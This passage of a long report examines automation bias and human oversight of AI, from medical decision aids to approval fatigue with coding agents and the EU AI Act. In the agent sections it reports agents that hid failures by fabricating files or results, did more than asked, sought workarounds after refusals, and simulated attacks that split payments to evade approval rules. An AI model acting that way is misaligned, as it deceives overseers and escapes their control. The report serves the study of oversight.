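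Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who asks staff which version of a program they prefer could easily buy the one that protects them least against the AI's mistakes.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it most and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second rise could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for a difference between them is not very strong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three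 kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing a reviewer to pause for 30 seconds on each of 200 daily cases would take 100 minutes a day. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead tested a ten-second pause, imposed only when people rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. However, people have to report their trust as they work, which also takes time.

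### Physicians with a failing AI

The AI's accuracy stayed about the same throughout each of these experiments. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forcing helps people notice that a good system has started to fail.

The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

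The physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its advice.

In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This difference has a margin of error of about 14 points by a rough calculation, so it does not prove that requiring physicians to answer first did harm. But there was no sign of the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

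The clearest evidence of what went wrong comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning, so they could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. But after seeing the advice, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their confidence in their first answers also fell during the session, sooner than their trust in the AI did.

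Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that is right 96% of the time will be right in 86% of their disagreements, but if its accuracy has dropped to 50%, it will be right in only 20% of them. Forcing gives people an opinion of their own, but they need to know how accurate the AI is now to judge whether to stick to it.

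Physicians who answered first could have noticed that the AI was becoming less reliable, because they could see how often it disagreed with them. For the same imaginary physician, disagreements would rise from about a quarter of cases in the first block to 80% in the last. Yet only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the decline when asked an open question after the experiment. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline, including 8 of the 24 who had answered first.

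A computer could easily count these disagreements and warn someone when they become more frequent. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions across many patients, since a doctor treating one patient at a time can't easily spot a trend. Collecting first answers would help with this monitoring even if it didn't improve individual decisions.

Few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 30 cases, as the one in this experiment did, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was broken, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the bad advice and how much from the mismatch. The mismatch did not noticeably harm the physicians' first answers, however. The blocks always came in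 the same order, and the physicians had no patient to examine, no other test results and no special training in overseeing the AI.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A display could show people when to doubt a machine. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their earlier trial found that AI-trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

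Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured rating of each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the colour depended on the average of three AI models' confidence ratings for the recommendation.

| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
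| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice in three of six cases had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. If the trials were comparable, the display would have recovered about half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

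The overall score does not show how much of the gain came from the three flawed cases. If all of it did, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those cases. But a reassuring colour could also have helped them accept sound advice. The trial did not test the colours separately from the accuracy statement.

Telling people how accurate an AI is seems to have a modest effect on its own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify images of tissue with help from an AI that always got one kind of image wrong. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made fewer errors on those images than students who read nothing about its accuracy, but the difference was clear only in the second half of their work with the AI. Reading that 80% were correct had a slightly weaker effect, though the difference between the two wordings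 could be due to chance. The uninformed students later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so they had followed its bad advice despite roughly knowing how often it was wrong. In another of their experiments, students who had read a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes with the AI's help than students who worked without it.

### What if the rating is wrong?

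A coloured rating is itself automation, and its users can rely on it too much. A physician who learns to look for red may stop examining everything else.

Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong recommendations, and physicians without ratings catch 50 of them. With ratings, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others. If the rating marks 80 of the errors red, they catch 66. If it marks only 40 red, they catch 38, fewer than without ratings. With these numbers, the rating has to flag more than 57% of the errors for physicians to catch more than they would without it. Marking sound advice red also does harm, because physicians may reject a correct diagnosis or waste time on it.

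The trial probably makes such ratings look more dependable than they would be in a clinic. One of the three models that rated the advice was GPT-5.1, which had also written it. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 may have detected them easily, but it would be less likely to detect its own mistakes. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could catch some of those, but not if all three models have the same false information, for example because they were trained on the same outdated guideline.

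The designers seem to have anticipated some of this. A single doubtful model is enough to prevent a green rating, and the usual safety warnings stay on the screen even when the rating is green. But if nearly everything is orange, the physician learns very little from the colour. Before using a rating like this, a hospital should test it on mistakes the AI has actually made and count how many are rated red.

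### When explanations help

Explanations, unlike a colour, let people judge the machine's reasoning, but they help only if checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed this with mazes. An AI suggested an answer to each maze and, for some participants, highlighted its path. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy or medium ones. Tracing a marked path takes much less work than finding one in a large maze, but only slightly less in a small one.

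Many explanations are harder to check than a marked path. If an AI says that a mole is suspicious because its border is irregular, the user has to judge the border to check the claim, and that is what they needed help with. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in such cases in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

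In one experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that classified ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

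| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Orson Xu, who led the study, told Columbia DBMI that a fluent explanation can make an AI's answer seem more plausible without making it more likely to be right.

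Written explanations still helped more than a bare prediction overall, because the AI was right most of the time. They added 4.8 points in each of the ten cases where it was right and subtracted 6.5 points in each of the two where it was wrong. They would do more harm than good if accepting one of the AI's errors were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as missing its correct advice. For someone deciding whether to see a doctor about a possible cancer, false reassurance could easily be that much worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar pattern. Giving people explanations and breaking the AI's advice into parts raised the share of correct advice they followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%.

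Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in a photograph, and report that wrong advice from the AI did them almost no harm. This is weak evidence that the physicians resisted the advice, because without the AI their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They had few right answers to lose, and a physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would have looked unaffected. Medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

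The experiments also varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Xu and colleagues recommend that people answer first, because seeing the advice first seemed to make more of them defer to it. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. However, the researchers counted people as deferring if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong, which would include a physician who did not know the answers. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group.

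Links to sources and expressions of uncertainty may work better than explanations of the AI's reasoning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which links to sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations increased their trust in both. People can open a source and check whether it supports the claim, much as they could check the highlighted path in the maze. Wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Such wording can help only when the AI is unsure of the answers it gets wrong.

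### Prompts compared with training

At least one experiment has compared training and prompts directly, though with online workers rather than professional supervisors. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a program that produced rules for when people should rely on an AI and when they should ignore it. The researchers taught these rules to some people in short lessons. In each lesson, people tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and were then shown the rule. Other people had no lessons but saw the relevant rule on the screen whenever it applied. Another group had both the lessons and the prompts. The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

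| | Neither | Prompts | Lessons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, accuracy | 77.2% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
| Traffic lights, seconds per photograph | 7.8 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Quiz, accuracy | 75.0% | 69.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |
| Quiz, seconds per question | 23.6 | 29.5 | 21.0 | 22.9 |

The only clear improvement over having neither lessons nor prompts came from lessons in the traffic-light task. Average accuracy was higher with lessons than with prompts in both tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. People given lessons also worked faster than people given prompts. Combining the two brought no extra benefit. The researchers tested everyone straight after the lessons, so the comparison favours training if people forget what they learned. They also measured overall accuracy, not how often people followed wrong advice.

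By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of doctors working without AI in which cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think analytically as they decide, improved diagnosis more than teaching about common reasoning errors. That teaching is more like a lecture on automation bias than practice with a machine that fails, the kind of training best supported by evidence.

Comparisons across experiments are even rougher. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, seeing one wrong diagnosis cut the share of people who followed the next wrong one by 16 points, and cognitive forcing cut reliance on wrong advice about meals by the same amount. Those 16 points were more than three-quarters of the errors in the practice experiment but a quarter of those in the forcing experiment. The tasks, people and machines differed, so this does not show that practice is three times as effective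 as forcing.

How long the effects last is even less certain. Operators have to remember their training until they need it, and the experiments on practice with failures tested people after a week at most. A prompt is always there, but people may stop paying attention to it. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the session with coloured ratings about 75, so neither could show how people respond to a prompt they have seen many times before. A trial could settle this by giving professionals prompts, practice with failures, both or neither, and planting errors in their ordinary work over several months.

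Prompts also need something to trigger them, a limitation that a longer trial would not remove. A display can attach a warning to a recommendation, but when the machine misses a fault, there is no recommendation to attach it to. Practice with missed faults made people look at their instruments more often while no alarm was on, which none of these prompts would do. An employer could instead prompt operators at set intervals, asking them to record a reading every few minutes, but Bainbridge's doubts about keeping a log would apply to that too.

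## Does the evidence apply to people who supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anyone who supervises one gets plenty of prompts, because many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, then hand back finished work for someone to accept. By late 2026 that work is often a software task that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one person may have several agents running at once.

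Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people took up agents early and researchers can test whether the result works. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for the agent, planned with it and reviewed its output, but rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small jobs, which left little to watch. Agents now take on much longer jobs, which weakens that reason for not watching.

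### Failures that look like good work

An autopilot can fail in a limited number of ways, and crews can rehearse many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail in advance, because agents choose their own steps. Their failures can also look like success, for example when the code runs and the summary reads well.

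*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice such failures. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made an error on another that caused an automatic check to fail, and made a "silent" error on the third that the check did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

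| Silent errors | Found and fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

People missed 43 of the 71 silent errors, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. As in the Berlin experiments, warning people that the machine could be wrong did little to help them catch its errors.

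The last two rows are less like the Berlin results. In the Berlin results, one wrong diagnosis made people check more thoroughly for the rest of a two-hour session. Here, a single correct task seems to have been enough to make people less careful. The 11 cases came from only six people, and some errors were far harder to find than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The visible failure also came with a comment that exposed the problem, so people got no practice at finding it themselves.

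Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants found more errors in the second round. The feedback may explain this, since feedback seemed to help the Berlin trainees, but participants may also have improved because they were more familiar with the task.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing someone to review an agent's code should therefore probably put programming skill ahead of experience with agents.

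### When checking takes as long as doing

An agent's code can take longer to check than an altitude reading, which a pilot can check in a second or two. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written was slow to understand, and one spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

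In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the error, so the difference does not measure how much longer a careful check takes. People who caught the error also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that rated reviewers by their activity would have given them lower scores. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish people who caught the error from those who missed it, which fits the poor record of such sensors in detecting workload.

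Suppose an agent finishes a job in an hour and a proper review takes two hours. Its supervisor can review only half of what it produces, or an eighth of what four such agents produce. Wiener and Curry observed that busy operators drop monitoring first, and this should apply fully to such a supervisor.

The rule for when a check is worthwhile also still applies, but it no longer justifies checking everything. Suppose one job in ten contains a serious error, a 15-minute look at the riskiest parts finds 40% of these errors, and a full hour's review finds 60%. The quick look is worthwhile if a missed error would cause more than 15 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 375 minutes of extra work. The other 45 minutes find only another 20% of the errors, so they are worthwhile only if a missed error would cause more than 45 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 2,250 minutes of extra work, which is nearly a working week.

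### A machine that keeps changing

An airliner's autopilot behaves much the same from one year to the next, so a pilot's experience of it stays useful, whereas AI agents change every few weeks. When Anthropic published a comparison of its agent with OpenAI's in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before and that this could change the results.

The habits supervisors form may therefore outlast the system they learned on. If a new release is worse at something, supervisors may be slow to notice, like the physicians who listened to heart sounds with an AI that was gradually failing. If it is better, people who remember the old mistakes may waste time looking for them. Practice with failures should still help, but an instructor would have to collect new failures after each release. Skills that do not depend on the agent, such as knowing what good code looks like,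 should last longer.

One supervisor sees too few cases to judge a new release of an agent quickly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate layers of oversight, where some people correct individual outputs while others look for trends across many tasks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The second group could test each release on past tasks with known answers before anyone relies on it.

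### When the agent reports on itself

The crew of Flight 401 only had to look at the altimeters to see their true altitude, but a supervisor who reads an agent's summary is relying on an account from the system that may have failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they could not reach or making up files. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often assumed that an agent had followed its plan, and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

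AI agents make this old problem worse. The chart on the Royal Majesty was also misleading, but the crew could have checked it against lights on the shore. An agent's supervisor may have to look for equivalent evidence by opening the changed files, reading the raw record of commands or running the program on an awkward input. Most of the earlier research measured whether people looked at reliable information that was in front of them. It is less useful for working out how to get people to look for information that isn't displayed.

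### Approval fatigue

Permission requests are meant to catch dangerous actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. A permission request works like an alarm that is nearly always false, because it appears for ordinary actions as well as dangerous ones.

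Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they review plans more closely. Plans may also need changing more often than single commands.

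Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. But the vigilance decrement and learned carelessness would both predict such a fall.

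The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though they didn't know what was being evaluated.

Besides the problem of tiredness, many requests are hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports fall under both). For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

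Approving commands one at a time also may not keep an agent to its assigned task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. When a user refuses a command, an agent, unlike an autopilot, typically looks for another way to do the same thing. A supervisor who objects to the aim of an action therefore has to say so as well as refuse the command.

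People seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience. In a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, that share rises to more than 40%, and the rate of interrupting the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Experienced users may have learned to watch the work and step in when necessary, or they may trust the agent too much and interrupt mainly when something goes visibly wrong. The usage data cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody recorded the errors that users missed.

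### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test an agent on every sequence of actions it might take, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. That person has to read a lot of fast, dense output, usually while trying to do their own job, so they take shortcuts. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills and judgement sharp, so they become less able to supervise it.

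The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, which will make later reviewers even less careful.

The first half of this argument has good support, including from Anthropic's experiment. The evidence that skills fade is more mixed, for both pilots and doctors. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users before their experiment, and one said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but participants in the experiment who had used agents more did not find fewer errors. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also about people who let AI do their work rather than supervise it, though in practice the two often go together. The feedback loop is a hypothesis that the paper does not test.

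Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, and want companies to combine them.

| Group | Examples | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | Fewer bad suggestions followed, but no clear overall gain |
| Choosing what people decide | Limits on what agents may do alone, automatic checks, related changes reviewed together | Little direct evidence |
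| Monitoring the overseer | Planted errors, records of review time | Works at airports, but needs many planted errors |
| Training | Regular work without AI, practice at judging output | Good for practice with failures, weak for lectures |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Rest kept up detection in Mackworth's experiments |
| Roles | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Mixed results for accountability and pay |

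The paper acknowledges some drawbacks of recording how long people take to review. The records are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge performance. Reviewers who know about the records can also learn to produce times that look good.

It also answers three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This is reasonable, but the second part cuts both ways, since a better agent also makes fewer mistakes to catch. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these are necessary, but point out that explanations can mislead, and that no screen design gives people rest or expertise. To those who expect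 well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, they answer that current systems have not reached that point and that the law requires oversight now. (The law's main requirements have since moved to later dates.)

### The case for fewer, harder decisions

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from approval fatigue. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own system. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

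Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands from its experiment through this check. The full results follow from the figures it published.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89.0% of the commands. Having a person review every request as well would have raised that to 89.6%. Interrupting someone hundreds of times is hard to justify for a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

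The table gives less support for leaving the hard cases to people. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so commands that got past the program were also more likely to get past a person. People might do better with five requests a day than with a hundred, because a larger share of the five would be dangerous, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

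Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no figure for how many safe commands auto mode blocks. Without that figure, the catch rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode had less harm overall, because that also depends on how often each mode's sessions were flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates of harm would be about the same.

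Automatic checks can also filter out requests that people should review. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents under different approval rules and assumed that each request made people more likely to approve the next. When the rules required approval only for certain amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the rules allowed without approval. Splitting a payment into small pieces always worked unless the rules also limited the total.

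The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on agents' freedom among their remedies, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They differ more over what happens to people who no longer see routine requests. Bainbridge's worry applies here, because someone who sees only the occasional hard case has had little reason to follow the work that led to it. Each request that reaches them should therefore come with an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and what the action would change, and they need enough time to check that explanation.

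### What European law asks of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act puts part of Wiener and Curry's advice into law. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that writes ordinary software would not.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies |
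|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI | Now |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Let overseers understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stay aware of automation bias | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

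Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to support the development of that knowledge, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

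The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Some guidance is now out of date, including that of Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), who told hospitals in June, in *The EU AI Act*, to be ready by August 2026.

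Article 26's requirement for authority and support is valuable because training is little use to an overseer who lacks the power or time to stop the machine. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Article 14's awareness requirement is weaker. A supplier must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output (wording as reproduced by activeMind.legal). Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and still followed it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has set a clear standard for when an overseer is aware enough, or for when oversight is effective. Neither article explicitly requires an employer to test whether its overseers catch errors, so a company could train its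 staff and document the training without finding out whether they do.
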